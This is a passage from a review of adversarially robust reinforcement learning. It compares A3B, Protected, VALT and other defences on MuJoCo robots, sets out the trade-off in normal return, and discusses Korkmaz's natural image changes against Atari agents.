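Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, start from the fact that an attacked agent doesn't know the true state. It sees one observation and can only say that the truth lies somewhere within the radius. Their method estimates which nearby states are the likely ones and penalises the agent for choosing actions that look good only if the observation is true. If the agent observes $\hat s$ and takes action $a$, the penalty is

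$$\delta(\hat s) = \left[R(\hat s, a) - \bar R(a)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\hat s')\right],$$

where $\bar R(a)$ is the reward that $a$ would earn on average over the estimated true states, and $\hat s'$ is the next observation. PPO then subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ from the advantage.

The estimate assumes that a sensible attacker chooses an effective false observation. For each candidate state, the method measures how much the actual observation changes the policy and divides this by the change that the best attack from that state would cause. A ratio near 1 means that an attacker in that state might well have reported this observation. If two candidates have ratios of 0.9 and 0.1, a softmax gives them weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Suppose the agent's action earns 1 in the observed state, 0.2 in the first candidate and 1 in the second. Its expected reward is then 0.45, so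 the immediate part of the penalty is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

The method uses no verified bounds, but it still runs 50 PGD steps to find the best attack from each candidate. It also needs two extra networks, one for the penalty and one to predict rewards in nearby states.

The table compares its best version, A3B, with the two bound-based methods under PA-AD.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
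|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 3,441 | 2,288 | 3,703 | 2,567 |
| WocaR-RL | 4,148 | 2,387 | 3,895 | 2,779 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 2,580 | 4,931 | 3,205 |

A3B scores highest in every test here, but the attackers were probably weak. Belaire and colleagues trained each attacker for 500 episodes, at most half a million steps, while Andam and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and tried 432 settings. RADIAL scored 3,703 on Walker2d here and 824 under PA-AD in the 2026 tests. Andam and colleagues left A3B out of their comparison because it had not converged after 2 million steps, so it has not been tested against their attackers.

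Belaire and colleagues also tested Protected, which trains several policies and learns which to use while under attack. It beat A3B under PA-AD on every robot except HalfCheetah, scoring 5,803 on Walker2d. However, it needs up to 800 full episodes against the attacker to adapt, which makes it unusable for a car. Without that adaptation, it scored 4,480 on Walker2d and did worse than A3B on all four robots.

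Virtual alternating training (VALT), from Nakanishi and colleagues, trains the agent against an imaginary opponent whose attacks come from the agent's own critic. In one version, VALT-EPS, the opponent shows the agent the worst observation, found with PGD, some of the time and a random one otherwise. If the agent's value is 4 under the worst observation and averages 10 under random ones, an opponent that picks the worst a fifth of the time gives a value of $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8.8$. The other version, VALT-SOFT, trains a small network to produce harmful observations more often than harmless ones.

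The table gives returns without an attack and under the worst of the attacks. "SAC with SA" adds a version of the SA penalty to plain SAC, and the VALT agents use the same penalty on every robot except Walker2d.

| Task | Plain SAC | SAC with SA | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
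| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

These agents needed 0.5 to 3 million training steps, fewer than any of the PPO agents in the same study. On Hopper, plain SAC with no defence scored 2,979 under attack, nearly twice as much as the best agent in the 2026 tests. The learning algorithm seems to matter more there than the robust loss, though Andam and colleagues' larger set of attackers might have lowered SAC's score further. The simple SA penalty beat both versions of VALT on Walker2d, and an SA-trained PPO agent beat them on Ant with 3,196.

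Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining WocaR-RL with SAC, but the combination didn't perform consistently across the four robots. Methods built on bounds have so far succeeded with PPO and DQN, so anyone who wants SAC's efficiency on a robot has few tested options beyond VALT and the SA penalty.

### The price in normal return

Robust agents often earn less reward when nobody attacks them, so whether they are worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If a robust agent earns $L$ less than a non-robust one in a normal episode and $G$ more in an attacked one, it earns more on average once the share of attacked episodes exceeds $L/(L+G)$. The table applies this formula to four pairs of agents from the tests above, assuming that every attack is the strongest one found.

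| Task | Less robust agent | More robust agent | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | SA (6,129 / 401) | RaC-Radial (5,585 / 4,644) | 11% |
| Walker2d | SA (6,129 / 401) | WocaR-RL with SA (4,800 / 4,444) | 25% |
| HalfCheetah | Plain SAC (10,985 / −51) | VALT-EPS (6,027 / 4,647) | 51% |
| Hopper | SA (3,555 / 1,129) | Advis (2,600 / 1,569) | 68% |

On Walker2d, robustness only modestly lowers performance in the absence of attacks. On Hopper, Advis is the most robust agent in the 2026 tests, but judged by average return it would still be a poor choice unless attackers were present more than two thirds of the time. Average return isn't the only consideration, since a fall may do far more harm than the lost reward reflects.

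The loss in normal return from robust training also varies. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial has the highest normal return of all eleven PPO agents and keeps 3,728 under attack. Plain SAC reaches nearly 11,000, but random noise alone cuts that to 6,411, so an imperfect sensor would erase much of its advantage.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

Verified bounds cover only the box around the true state, and real observations can change in other ways. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) altered Atari screens by changing the brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating or shifting the picture slightly, tilting its perspective, and adding compression artefacts. None of these changes requires access to the agent. The paper measured the share of its achievable score that the agent lost, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (total collapse).

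Such changes did as much damage to ordinarily trained agents as a conventional attack, and often left the image closer to the original by a measure designed to match human perception. In James Bond, a brightness and contrast change caused damage of 0.91, while a strong gradient-based attack caused 0.45 and altered the image more visibly.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA and RADIAL and concluded that the ordinary ones were more robust. The evidence is mixed. The table shows the loss for four of the six changes, at settings Korkmaz chose for the ordinary agents.

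| Change | BankHeist: SA / RADIAL / ordinary | Pong: SA / RADIAL / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |

Nearly every agent collapses, so these settings are too harsh to show which agents are more robust, and the one large difference favours SA. The evidence for Korkmaz's conclusion comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels to every pixel destroyed the adversarially trained agent's score but hardly affected the ordinary agent's. Korkmaz also found the ordinary agents more robust to rotation, contrast changes and compression artefacts over a wide range of strengths.

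This is consistent with the certificates, because the usual training radius for Atari is one brightness level and a shift of 3.1 lies outside it. But it does show that an agent can become more fragile just beyond the changes it trained on. Korkmaz suggests that robust training teaches the network to resist fine-grained noise but leaves it more exposed to broad, smooth changes such as brightness. The experiments don't isolate this cause, and they cover only DQN agents and a few games.

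Liang and colleagues acknowledge work by Korkmaz that points to the same weakness, and don't dispute it. They restrict their method to the standard box and leave other attacks, such as a visible patch on part of the image, to later research. A wider perturbation set could cover brightness, since a uniform shift adds only one number, and a bound over that number would be much tighter than one that lets every pixel move by 20 levels independently. Rotation and blur are harder to describe this way, and none of the agents compared here trained against them.
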